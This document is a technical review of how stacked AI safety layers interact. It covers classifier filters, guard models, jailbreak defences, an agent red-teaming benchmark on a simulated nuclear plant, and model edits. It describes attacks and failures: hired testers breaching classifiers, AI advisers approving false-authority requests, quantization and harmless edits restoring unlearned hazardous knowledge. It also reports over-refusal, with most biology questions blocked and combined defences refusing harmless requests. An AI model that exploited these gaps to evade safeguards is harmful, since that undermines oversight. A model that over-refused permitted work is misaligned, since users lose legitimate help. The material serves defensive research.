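An output check that receives only the reply has the same information as one placed after a redactor that deletes the whole prompt. "Yes, two a day is fine" is harmless if the user asked about cups of coffee, but dangerous if the user asked about a tablet with a limit of one a day. Suppose a chatbot gives this reply 1,000 times, and 10 of those replies are dangerous. A check that always gives the same verdict on the same text must either pass them all and miss the 10 dangerous replies, or block them all, including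 the 990 harmless ones.

Anthropic has built some stacks that check prompts and replies separately and others that check them together. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version, which has one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a test on chemistry-related questions, the two classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of queries that the model had not refused.

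*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the earlier system's separate prompt and reply classifiers with an "exchange classifier". It assesses the prompt first, then evaluates the reply in batches as the model writes it, using the prompt as context. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, attributes part of the earlier system's weakness to judging prompts and replies separately.

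The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the team developed a cheaper system with two stages. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model computes anyway while writing. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also judges the exchange. The final score is

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier,

and the system refuses if z is too high. The table compares the designs on real traffic.

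| Design | Computing cost, relative to separate classifiers | Share of queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The two-stage designs avoid a drawback of ordinary gates, any one of which can refuse a request on its own. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of it. As an ordinary gate, the probe would have refused about one query in 18. However, the second classifier never checks an exchange that the probe fails to flag.

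Anthropic compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported for its original classifiers in 2025. Joint judging cannot explain most of that drop, because the separate classifiers in the newer comparison had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. These rates count every refusal, justified or not, so they are upper limits on false refusals.

Judging prompt and reply together seems to catch more attacks than judging them separately, but the evidence is not conclusive. Hired testers achieved 13 serious breaches in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. The two later designs, which also judge prompt and reply together, had similarly low breach rates, which strengthens the case. However, the exchange classifier also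 used a larger model to judge replies than the old system did, which may explain some of the improvement.

Joint judging can still produce many false refusals if the rule itself is broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that many were harmless. The system passed these questions to a less capable model instead of refusing them. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced these interventions by about 85% in the company's tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between models said its users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the earlier version's interventions.

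A longer prompt can also change a classifier's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested guard models on systems that add retrieved documents to a user's question. The guard models judged the same reply twice, once with the question alone and once with the documents included, and some verdicts flipped. The flip rate depended on which language model had written the reply.

### Replies that a check was not tuned for

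A guard model learns from examples, and the model it protects may write differently from those examples. In the same study, eight language models replied to the same queries, and no model's replies produced the fewest flipped verdicts with every guard. Gemma 7B's replies produced the fewest with two versions of Llama Guard but the most with another guard model, GPT-oss-20B.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models were more reliable on replies from some language models than others, and suggests that their training data is a cause. Some guards were trained on replies from a single model, as Aegis-Guard was with Mistral, while guards trained on more varied replies were more reliable across different models.

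Any step that changes how the model writes can cause the same mismatch. Suppose developers tuned the shop's output check to block refund promises, using sentences such as "We will refund you in full." Another team then edits the system prompt to make replies shorter, and the model starts writing "Refund: yes". The check's score drops below the threshold, so the promise reaches the customer even though nobody changed the check and the new system prompt contains nothing unsafe.

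A gate can also cause a mismatch. When the biology classifier reroutes a question from Fable 5 to another model, any output check tuned on Fable 5's replies is applied to the other model's replies instead. The linear probe is tied even more closely to its model, because its input is that model's internal activations.

Mismatches also affect the tools used to score a stack. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* used a keyword detector to count refusals. Before any filtering, the detector counted three refusals of harmless prompts, but one was a normal answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

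For these reasons, a measurement on one arrangement of layers may not hold for another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* treats the same seven layers in a different order as a different system.

### Ten guardrails in a simulated control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordered stack of safety layers around a team of AI agents that run a simulated nuclear power plant. The five agents, a senior operator, three other operators and a safety adviser, all run on the same language model. Attackers send messages to the team, and an attack succeeds if the plant loses a critical safety function such as core cooling. The simulator determines this from the state of the plant, so the result does not depend on an AI judge.

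In Lee and colleagues' system, ten optional guardrails run in a fixed order, and each can allow, modify or block what passes through it. The stack checks where a message came from before it checks whether the sender may request that class of action. Near the end, a safety adviser can veto an action, and in one of the adviser's modes the senior operator can override the veto. A hard-coded lock then forbids certain actions outright, such as silencing the alarm for a reactor shutdown. The lock comes after the adviser so that overriding a veto can never authorise a forbidden action.

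Unlike with ideal gates, the order matters here, because an override can turn a refusal into permission.

The simulator also checks at startup that each guardrail has the components it depends on. For example, a guardrail that requires two people to approve high-impact actions depends on another component to classify the action. If an engineer enables the approval guardrail without the classifier, the simulator rejects the setup with a configuration error. This check finds missing layers, but it cannot detect interference between layers that are present.

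Lee and colleagues ran the plant with and without the guardrails, and with and without the adviser. In these runs the adviser could report concerns but could not veto anything. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Plant at the start | Guardrails | GPT-5.4 mini, no adviser | GPT-5.4 mini, adviser | Claude Haiku 4.5, no adviser | Claude Haiku 4.5, adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
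| Normal | off | 26.4 | 18.1 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Normal | on | 20.8 | 1.4 | 33.3 | 43.1 |
| Coolant leak | off | 23.6 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 33.3 |
| Coolant leak | on | 29.2 | 29.2 | 44.4 | 33.3 |

In the second row, adding the adviser cut successful attacks from 20.8% to 1.4% with GPT-5.4 mini but raised them from 33.3% to 43.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from people who falsely claimed authority, while the GPT adviser opposed the same requests. An adviser that approves a harmful request may make the other agents more likely to carry it out.

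The other three rows do not show that an adviser helps one model and harms the other. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the adviser lowered the attack success rate in all three. With GPT-5.4 mini, it raised the rate from 23.6% to 40.3% during a coolant leak without guardrails. Averaged over all four rows, the adviser lowered the rate by about three percentage points with either model.

Each figure comes from about 72 sessions and a single random seed. In the second row, successful attacks fell from 15 to 1 with GPT-5.4 mini, which is hard to attribute to chance. The rise from 24 to 31 with Claude Haiku 4.5 could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues say the largest effects need confirmation with repeated seeds.

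The ten guardrails also had mixed effects. On average, they reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 27.1% to 20.2% with GPT-5.4 mini, but were associated with a slight rise, from 36.4% to 38.5%, with Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails respond to structured requests for action, while Claude Haiku 4.5 more often wrote free prose that the classifier could not recognise. If so, this is the same mismatch as in the shop's refund check. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify guardrails separately from the model they surround.

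The attacker wrote new messages for each model in these runs, so the table is a poor guide to which model is safer. When Lee and colleagues replayed 149 identical sessions, attacks succeeded in 11.4% with GPT-5.4 mini and 8.7% with Claude Haiku 4.5, which reverses the earlier ranking. They also replayed the sessions against two other models. At least one of the four models failed in 50 sessions, but all four never failed in the same session. The failures overlapped about as much as chance would predict, although Lee and colleagues call them nearly disjoint. If the models had failed independently at their measured rates, at least one would have failed in about 55 sessions and all four in practically none.

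### More caution or better discrimination?

Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt may make a model refuse more harmful requests only because it refuses more of everything. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates this effect from an improvement in telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The study tested 28 defences and combinations of them on LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images as well as text.

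Let p(x) be the probability that the model refuses request x, and p′(x) the probability after adding a defence. Their first measure is the average of

p′(x) − p(x),

calculated separately for harmful and harmless requests. The second measure is how much the defence widens the gap between the refusal probabilities of the two groups. A "safety shift" raises refusals in both groups without necessarily widening the gap. "Harmfulness discrimination" widens it.

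Safety training and safety reminders in the system prompt mostly produced a shift. Rewriting the request, for instance by having the model first describe the image or state what the user wants, improved discrimination. Adding random noise to the input did little.

The table shows the results of combining two defences. The first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful requests refused, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests answered.

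| Defences | Model size and test set | Neither | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder and safety training | 13B, MOSSBench | 30 / 96 | 47 / 92 | 49 / 88 | 74 / 62 |
| Stating the user's intention and reminder | 7B, MM-SafetyBench | 6 / 98 | 7 / 98 | 12 / 96 | 36 / 97 |
| Stating the user's intention and reminder | 13B, MOSSBench | 30 / 96 | 26 / 97 | 47 / 92 | 49 / 90 |
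| Replacing the image with a description, and reminder | 7B, MM-SafetyBench | 6 / 98 | 16 / 95 | 12 / 96 | 96 / 25 |

In the first row, both defences make the model more cautious. Separately, they reduced the share of harmless requests it answered by 4 and 8 percentage points, but together they reduced it by 34. Some extra loss is expected, because each defence moves more requests close to the point of refusal, where the other can push them over. If the model's caution followed a bell curve and the two shifts added up, it would still answer about 80% of harmless requests. It answered only 62%, so the defences apparently reinforced each other.

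Long and colleagues argue that combining a defence of each type gives a better balance. The second row supports this, since the combination refused three times as many harmful requests as the reminder alone, without refusing more harmless ones. In the third row, the same combination did hardly better than the reminder alone.

The last row shows two mild defences that together blocked nearly everything, possibly because the reminder tells the model to examine carefully an image that the other defence has removed. When Long and colleagues combined removing the image with a different defence, which changes how the model chooses its words, the model still answered 95% of harmless requests. The larger model also answered more of them under the combination in the last row, at 80%.

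The exact percentages apply to older models with weak defences of their own. Long and colleagues found the same two effects in several newer models, including the text-only Llama 3.1 8B, but for these they measured only refusal probabilities, by asking each model whether it would refuse. On LLaVA-1.5, the defences' scores from this method correlated only moderately with their scores from actual replies. When scoring actual replies, they counted phrases such as "I am sorry" as refusals and did not assess whether the other replies were useful. They would therefore have missed the loss of usefulness if a defence made the model answer harmless requests vaguely.

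## Do safety changes made to the model itself survive one another?

Filters check what goes into and comes out of a model, but developers also change the model itself. They adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. They may train the model to refuse certain requests, edit an outdated fact, or remove hazardous knowledge, a process called unlearning. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) describes editing and unlearning as the same kind of operation. If θ stands for all the weights and T for the method, then

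θ′ = T(θ), and the change is Δ = θ′ − θ.

Further training and compression fit the same description. Each method starts from the weights the last one left, and nothing in those weights shows which values an earlier change depends on, so a later change can overwrite it. The survival test still applies in principle, but nobody can write "does not know how to culture this pathogen" as a formula in terms of the weights. Developers therefore have to measure whether the earlier change survived.

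Developers compress a model to make it smaller and cheaper to run, not to make it safer. They either store each weight with fewer bits (quantization) or set some weights to zero (pruning). *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) calls quantization to 4 bits the standard final step before release, because it cuts memory use to a quarter and running costs by a factor of two to three. If a developer tests a model's safety before this step, the weights tested are different from the ones users receive.

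### How rounding can restore forgotten knowledge

*QUAIL* (2026) explains the danger using a simple form of quantization. With N bits, the permitted values lie at equal distances

s = (w_max − w_min) / 2ᴺ,

and each weight moves to the nearest one. Suppose the weights range from −1 to 1. With 4 bits, s is 0.125, and a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.25. If unlearning has lowered that weight to 0.27, it also becomes 0.25, so the change has vanished. With 8 bits, s is about 0.008, and the two weights become roughly 0.297 and 0.273, which preserves most of the change.

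If the weights fall at random between the permitted values, a change of size δ, smaller than the step s, alters the rounded value with probability δ/s, which is 24% in the 4-bit example. If the change is one hundredth of a step, rounding erases it in 99% of the weights and moves the other 1% by a whole step. The average change stays the same, but it is now concentrated in a few randomly selected weights. Rounding therefore does not necessarily restore everything the model had forgotten.

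In experiments, quantization partly reversed unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* applied 4-bit quantization to models after unlearning and found that some forgotten knowledge returned with every gradient-based method tested, with recovery gaps of 0.06 to 0.07. These methods typically make small adjustments to many weights, and rounding can erase small adjustments. The paper proposes larger changes to fewer weights. If an update of fixed overall length is spread evenly over k weights instead of all d, each change is √(d/k) times as large, so using 1% of the weights makes each change ten times as large. The method also sets a minimum size for the changes, and if that minimum exceeds one rounding step, rounding cannot erase any of them.

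*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead looks for weight values at which the model has forgotten the material and would still lack it after rounding shifts those values slightly. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this required perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights.

Other unlearning methods resist quantization to varying degrees. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) used MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether a model has forgotten particular news articles or books. After 4-bit quantization, its model's score on knowledge from the forgotten news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8, but its score on the forgotten books fell from 30.9 to 25.5. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearning, including of hazardous knowledge, mostly survived both 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, although 4-bit quantization made the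 model somewhat less capable overall. Whether compression undoes unlearning thus depends on both the unlearning method and the compression method.

### Ten methods in both orders

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic study of such pairs. The researchers tested 417 compositions of three editing methods, three unlearning methods and four compression methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights. To test editing, they edited in batches of 50 new answers to factual questions and scored how well the model reproduced them, from 0 to 1.

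They use two measures of how well a pair of methods combines. Let κ₁ and κ₂ be the scores for one goal, such as successful editing, in the two possible orders. Then

order-free error = 1 − max(κ₁, κ₂), and order sensitivity = |κ₁ − κ₂|.

Order-free error measures what remains wrong in the better order, and order sensitivity measures how much the order matters. For example, the editing method MEMIT scored 0.95 when the pruning method Wanda had already removed a quarter of the weights, and 0.70 when Wanda ran afterwards. The paper lists an order-free error of 0.05 and an order sensitivity of 0.24, calculated before rounding the scores. Its printed formula for order-free error uses the lower of the two scores, but its description and tables use the higher, as this report does.

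The table gives editing scores at stronger compression. Fine-tuning is ordinary further training on the new facts, LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and MEMIT changes the layers thought to store facts.

| Editing method | Compression method | Edit, then compress | Compress, then edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Wanda, 45% of weights removed | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| LoRA | Wanda, 45% of weights removed | 0.37 | 0.74 |
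| MEMIT | Wanda, 45% of weights removed | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| LoRA | GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| MEMIT | GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Fine-tuning | AWQ, 4 bits | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LoRA | AWQ, 4 bits | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| MEMIT | AWQ, 4 bits | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Pruning a model after editing it with fine-tuning or LoRA destroyed many of the edits, while pruning it first preserved most of them. For quantization, the better order depended on the method. Editing first worked better with GPTQ, and compressing first worked better with AWQ, though the order hardly mattered for MEMIT edits with either.

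For the right-hand column, Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed the model, edited it and then compressed it again, so the results reflect more than a change of order. They added the second compression because most compression methods require developers to decompress a model before changing it. This may help explain why pruning first worked well, since the second pruning may have removed many of the same weights as the first.

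The large effect of order for MEMIT and Wanda also seems to depend on the model and on how many weights Wanda removes. When Wanda removed 35% of the weights instead of 25%, the scores for the two orders were 0.85 and 0.86. The gap between orders was about 0.05 on a version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions, and 0.01 or less on two models from other developers.

### Unlearning before and after compression

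Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested unlearning with WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Guessing gives 25%, so a good method brings the score close to that. Llama 3 8B scored 58% before unlearning. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representation of the hazardous topics, lowered the score to 29%. Gradient difference, which trains the model to predict hazardous text less well while keeping its predictions on other text, lowered it to 26%.

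| Unlearning method | Compression method | Unlearning only | Unlearn, then compress | Compress, then unlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | GPTQ, 4 bits | 29% | 27% | 45% |
| RMU | AWQ, 4 bits | 29% | 29% | 27% |
| RMU | Wanda, 45% removed | 29% | 29% | 39% |
| Gradient difference | Wanda, 45% removed | 26% | 46% | 50% |

RMU survived all three kinds of compression but worked poorly on models that GPTQ or Wanda had already compressed. With GPTQ, the order may matter partly because RMU changed the model less when applied after compression. That model also kept more general ability, scoring 58% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 53% when RMU came first.

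In the last row, neither order worked. Pruning with Wanda alone lowered the original model's score to 50%. When gradient difference came first, the model scored 46% after the same pruning, so pruning had restored most of the hazardous knowledge. When pruning came first, gradient difference had no measurable effect.

Editing and unlearning can also conflict, with the later change weakening the earlier one, as in the two-motor example. After unlearning with gradient difference, 50 harmless factual edits with LoRA raised the WMDP score from 26% to 54%, close to its level before unlearning. When the edits came first, the hazardous knowledge mostly stayed hidden, with a WMDP score of 30%, but the editing score fell from 1.00 to 0.44.

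The order-free error does not show this failure because it takes the best result for each goal separately. The pair gets an error of 0 for editing and 0.30 for unlearning, close to the 0.25 or so that perfect unlearning would leave. These figures come from different orders, and no single model achieves both. An engineer who has to release one model needs both scores from the same order.

RMU and MEMIT, by contrast, barely affected each other. RMU changes the third layer and MEMIT the fourth to eighth. To test whether this separation explained the result, Kolbeinsson and colleagues made both methods change the same layers, and the order still had almost no effect. They attribute this to precision, because each method changes how the model handles specific content and the edited facts had nothing to do with weapons. The experiment did not test edits and unlearning requests that concern the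 same subject.

A developer who tested only general ability after compression would have missed most of these failures. When MEMIT was combined with Wanda at 25%, the order of the two changed the editing score by 0.24 but the MMLU score by less than half a percentage point.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also applied Wanda (compression), RMU (unlearning) and MEMIT (editing) in all six orders. They suggest compressing first, then unlearning, then editing. On the instruction-trained model, that order gave an editing score of 0.87 and a WMDP score of 31% (lower is better). Editing first, then compressing, then unlearning did better on both, with 0.95 and 27%, though its MMLU score was three percentage points lower. The suggested order also conflicts with their finding that, when only two methods are combined, unlearning generally works better before compression.

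### When one defence relies on what another removes

A later defence can also disable an earlier one by working as intended. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) reviewed combinations of defences for machine-learning models and identified two causes of failure. The later defence may remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on, or override the earlier one's changes. They call both cases conflicts, but in this report's terms they are undoing, because some other model might satisfy both aims.

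Watermarking followed by adversarial training is an example of the first cause. Suppose a company wants to prove that it owns an image classifier. Before training, it adds a small white square to some of the training images and labels them all with one chosen class. The trained model assigns that class to any image containing the square, which a model built independently would not do. This watermark is a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, that the company planted for its own use.

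The company then uses adversarial training, which exposes the model to slightly altered images so that small alterations no longer change its answers. This training also weakens the model's response to the white square, so the company can no longer rely on the watermark to prove ownership, even though neither defence has malfunctioned.

Szyller and Asokan tested this pair and several similar ones in 2023. Duddu and colleagues list their results for three ways of proving ownership. The second training method, differential privacy, adds noise to limit the influence of any single example.

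| Proof of ownership | With adversarial training | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark in the model | fails | fails |
| Watermark in the dataset | fails | works |
| Fingerprint taken from the finished model | works | works |

The fingerprint records how the model already behaves, so it does not depend on a planted weakness. The dataset watermark survived differential privacy because its marked images resembled ordinary training images, so the noise did not suppress them as outliers. A designer can sometimes use such details to make two defenses work together. Duddu and colleagues cite a watermark that survived adversarial training because its alterations to the images were larger than those the training covered.

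A common rule of thumb is that two defences work together if they act at different stages, meaning before, during or after training. It wrongly approves the watermark and adversarial training. Duddu and colleagues offer a more detailed procedure, called Def\Con:

1. If both defences act at the same stage, predict failure if the later one changes the whole model or dataset. Otherwise predict success.
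2. If they act at different stages, check whether the earlier defence relies on a weakness. If it does not, predict success.
3. If it does, predict failure if the later defence protects against that weakness, even as a side effect.

The procedure correctly predicts that the watermark will fail when combined with adversarial training. The two act at different stages, and the watermark relies on a backdoor, while adversarial training suppresses backdoors as a side effect.

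Duddu and colleagues compared the two rules by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of working combinations a rule approves and the share of failing ones it rejects. On eight combinations with known results, Def\Con approved four of the five that worked and rejected all three that failed, for a balanced accuracy of 90%. The stage rule also approved four of the five but rejected none of the failures, for a balanced accuracy of 40%, lower than the 50% that approving every combination would have scored.

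The eight known combinations had also guided the design of Def\Con, so thirty new ones are a fairer test. On these, Def\Con scored 81% and the stage rule scored 36%. Adjusting the defences' settings then made one failing pair work, as Def\Con had predicted, which raised Def\Con's score to 86%. The stage rule would score 37% on the same basis.

Few of the thirty combinations failed. In all five failures that Def\Con caught, a watermark based on a backdoor was followed by a defence that removes backdoors. Def\Con still missed two failures after the adjustment, and one of them shows a gap in the procedure. Adversarial training had enabled a face classifier to answer correctly on 37% of deliberately altered images, but pruning, used here to remove backdoors, reduced this to zero. Def\Con predicted success because it checks whether one defence overrides the other's changes only when both act at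 the same stage, and pruning came at a later stage.

Def\Con's first step could be too strict for language models. Editing, unlearning and quantization all come after the main training, and quantization changes the whole model, so the procedure would predict that quantization undoes any edit. Yet edits made with MEMIT scored 0.93 after quantization with AWQ. Def\Con can identify pairs worth testing, but it does not measure how much of the earlier change survives.

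### One risk falls and another rises

A single defence can also weaken protections from the model's original training. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) compared 32 defended models with the same models before the defence. They trained 18 of the defended models themselves and took the other 14 from other researchers' releases. Each defence targeted safety, fairness or privacy, and they measured three risks in each of the other two categories. They left out comparisons in which the original risk was close to zero and changed little, because percentages would have been misleading.

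Of the remaining 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change. The other risk rose in 83 of these and fell in 45. The table gives examples of the changes, relative to the original level of risk.

| Defence | Aim | Model | Other risk | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | privacy | Llama 3.2 1B | following harmful instructions | +35% |
| RMU | privacy | Llama 3.2 1B | following harmful instructions | −8% |
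| Unbias | fairness | Llama 3.2 1B | judging privacy differently from people | +36% |
| Task Vector | fairness | Gemma 2 2B | following harmful instructions | +56% |
| DAMA | fairness | Llama 2 13B | following harmful instructions | +62% |
| DPO | safety | Llama 3.1 8B | answering requests for private data | −50% |
| Safe Unlearning | safety | Mistral v0.2 | revealing memorised e-mail addresses | +60% |
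| Safe Unlearning | safety | Mistral v0.2 | agreeing with stereotypes | +156% |

In absolute terms, the model in the first row failed to refuse 37% of harmful instructions before the privacy defence and 50% after it.

Among the models that Meng and colleagues trained, fairness defences had the worst side effects, with 22 significant increases in other risks and 8 decreases. Safety defences had 9 increases and 17 decreases, and privacy defences had almost equal numbers of each. But a defence's aim does not determine its side effects, as NPO and RMU show. The method does not determine them either, since DPO made privacy judgements 28% worse in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 9% better in an 8-billion-parameter one.

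The significance tests compared five pairs of runs on the same prompts with different random seeds. They rule out most chance variation in how a model words its replies, but they do not show that training the same defence again would have the same side effects. Some statistically significant changes were also less than 2%.

Whether a side effect showed up depended on the test. After Safe Unlearning, the Mistral model was no more likely than before to answer direct requests for private information, but when the researchers tried to extract e-mail addresses it had memorised, they succeeded 60% more often. On Llama 3.2 1B, the same defence improved the result for direct requests by 31% and worsened the result for e-mail extraction by 13%.

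Any further training might have had these effects, so Meng and colleagues trained four of the models on school mathematics instead of applying the defences, with a similar number and size of updates. In two cases, the risk that had risen under the defence fell. In the other two it still rose, but only by about a third as much. In one of these, the increase was 56% with Task Vector and 20% with the mathematics training. The defences therefore seem to have caused most of the increase in these four cases, though ordinary retraining can also have side effects.

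### What the neurons show

Meng and colleagues then looked for a mechanism in seven selected cases. Neurons are internal units of a language model whose activation changes with the text. For each risk, they estimated which neurons most affected the probability of a telltale word, such as "Sure" in response to a harmful request. They took the neurons that mattered for both the targeted risk and the other one, and turned each up and down. In every case, 30 to 185 neurons lowered one risk while raising the other.

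To test whether these neurons contributed to the side effects, the researchers reset the neurons' activations in the defended model to their values in the original model. In the five cases where the other risk had risen, this reversed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase. Resetting randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had less effect.

They also repeated the training with these neurons' weights frozen. The defences still met their original targets, and the increase in the other risk shrank by 35% in one case and disappeared in another. In a third, the risk fell below its original level (a 196% reduction in the increase), which suggests that freezing did more than prevent the side effect.

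This is good evidence that the shared neurons contribute to the side effects in these cases, but not that they are the main cause. Meng and colleagues call them one possible pathway. The resetting experiment measured the probability of a single word, only a rough proxy for what a model would write. To use freezing as a remedy, a developer must also know before training starts which other risk to protect against.

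### Larger models and untested defences

None of these experiments used a model with more than 13 billion weights, and Duddu and colleagues used small image classifiers. Kolbeinsson and colleagues say it is unknown whether their results hold at other scales. They did compare Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, and found that order had a similar average effect in both, 3.6% and 2.5%. But the better order sometimes differed between the two models. Pruning with Wanda before fine-tuning, rather than after, raised the larger model's score on reworded questions about its new facts from 76% to 80%, but lowered the smaller model's from 75% to 65%.

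The mechanisms are more likely to carry over to other models than the numbers. Rounding erases small weight changes in a model of any size. It might erase more in a large model, because an update of the same overall length is spread over more weights and so changes each one less. A defence that removes backdoors will threaten a watermark that depends on one, however large the model. The best order for applying the changes and the size of a side effect differed even between models of similar size, so a developer cannot take them from a published table.

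Duddu and colleagues designed Def\Con to cover defences that they had not tested. To use it, a developer has to know when the new defence acts, whether it relies on a weakness, and which weaknesses it removes as a side effect. The side effects are the hardest to know because researchers have not studied many of them. Only 4 of the 11 defences still applied when Duddu and colleagues moved from images to census records. These gave two valid combinations, and Def\Con predicted both correctly. Duddu and colleagues left language models to future work, and they do not claim that their two causes are the only ones.

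A fixed list of risks, such as the nine that Meng and colleagues measured, has a similar limit. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) instead compares a model before and after a change, using an automatic search for differences in behaviour that nobody specified in advance. The paper applies this method to an edited model, an unlearned model and one trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The search can only find differences that its prompts bring out, and the example of the memorised e-mail addresses shows how much can depend on the prompt.

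Developers of large commercial models apply several changes in a row and put filters around the result. Meng and colleagues tested one defence at a time and deliberately left out filters. Filters could block some of the extra harmful replies or hide the change from anyone who tests only the complete product.

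## Do tests of single layers predict how the whole stack behaves?

Developers usually test safety layers one at a time and then estimate what the stack will do. If every layer is an ideal gate, the stack lets an item through exactly when every gate does, so an engineer who kept each gate's verdict on each test item could work out the stack's verdicts without building it. But test reports tend to give only rates, such as "misses 10% of harmful requests", and combining rates requires an assumption about how the layers' errors overlap. If some layers change what others receive, even the item-by-item verdicts are not enough to predict what the stack will do.

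### Misses multiply and false refusals accumulate

Suppose gate i misses a share mᵢ of harmful items and refuses a share fᵢ of harmless ones. If the gates err independently, then for n gates together

misses = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ, and

false refusals = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ).

The first formula is the usual argument for stacking. Five gates that each miss 10% of harmful items would together miss one in 100,000. The second formula shows that stacking also increases refusals of harmless requests. Five gates that each refuse 2% of these requests would together refuse 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

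In practice the errors often overlap. For two gates that judge the same items, the chance P that both miss is

P = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the gates miss exactly the same items. The formula is a rearranged definition of correlation, since P − m₁m₂ is the covariance of two yes-or-no outcomes and √(m(1 − m)) is the standard deviation of each. Two gates that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, together miss 5.5% instead of 1%. The second gate still helps, but it removes less than half of the first gate's misses instead of nine tenths.

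Overlapping errors, however, lower the combined rate of false refusals. Two gates that each refuse 2% of harmless requests together refuse 3.96% if they err independently, but only 2.98% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because they refuse more of the same requests.

Gates can miss the same requests more often than chance predicts, even if they have nothing in common. Suppose every gate catches the easier half of all harmful requests, and each gate independently misses 20% of the harder half. Each gate then misses 10% of all harmful requests, and 2% get past two gates. Multiplying the two gates' overall miss rates would predict only 1%. As *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) points out, Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that such differences in difficulty are enough to make separately developed programs fail together.

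### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

Yang measured the overlap on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which a gate ought to block, such as deleting a company's database or publishing a password. One gate was a set of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Every gate received the proposed action separately and none could alter it, so the gates could not interfere with one another. If they all missed the same action more often than the multiplication formula predicts, the excess comes from shared blind spots.

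| Pair of gates | Misses of each alone | Predicted joint misses | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges missed the same 29 of the 560 harmful actions, a correlation of about 0.43. The rules and the judge missed the same 7, a correlation just below zero.

The judges may miss the same actions because they reason alike, or because some actions are hard for any judge. Yang tried to separate these explanations by scoring each action's difficulty by how many of the other gates missed it. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess, depending on which gates supplied the score and how Yang counted misses, so the data do not settle the question.

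The result for the rules is also weaker than the table suggests. Their developers had tuned them on 300 of the actions and added rules after finding gaps in another 630. On the remaining 189, the rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 53%. Yang also formally tested whether the rules and the judges err independently, with limits fixed before collecting the final judge data, and did not establish independence for any pair. No attacker adapted to the gates in these measurements. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them.

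### How many layers is a stack worth?

Yang also expresses overlap as a number of equivalent layers. For k gates with miss rates m₁ to m_k that jointly miss a share P,

n = ln P / ln g, where g = (m₁ × … × m_k)^(1/k).

Here g is the geometric mean of the miss rates. Since gⁿ = P, the real stack lets through as much as n independent gates would if each missed a share g. For the two judges in the table, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so n is 1.32. For the rules and the judge, g is 0.119 and P is 0.0125, so n is 2.06.

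Each pair of judges was worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, and the rules paired with one judge were worth 1.80 to 2.13. Using judges from different suppliers helped little. Yang tested another judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions, and its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers.

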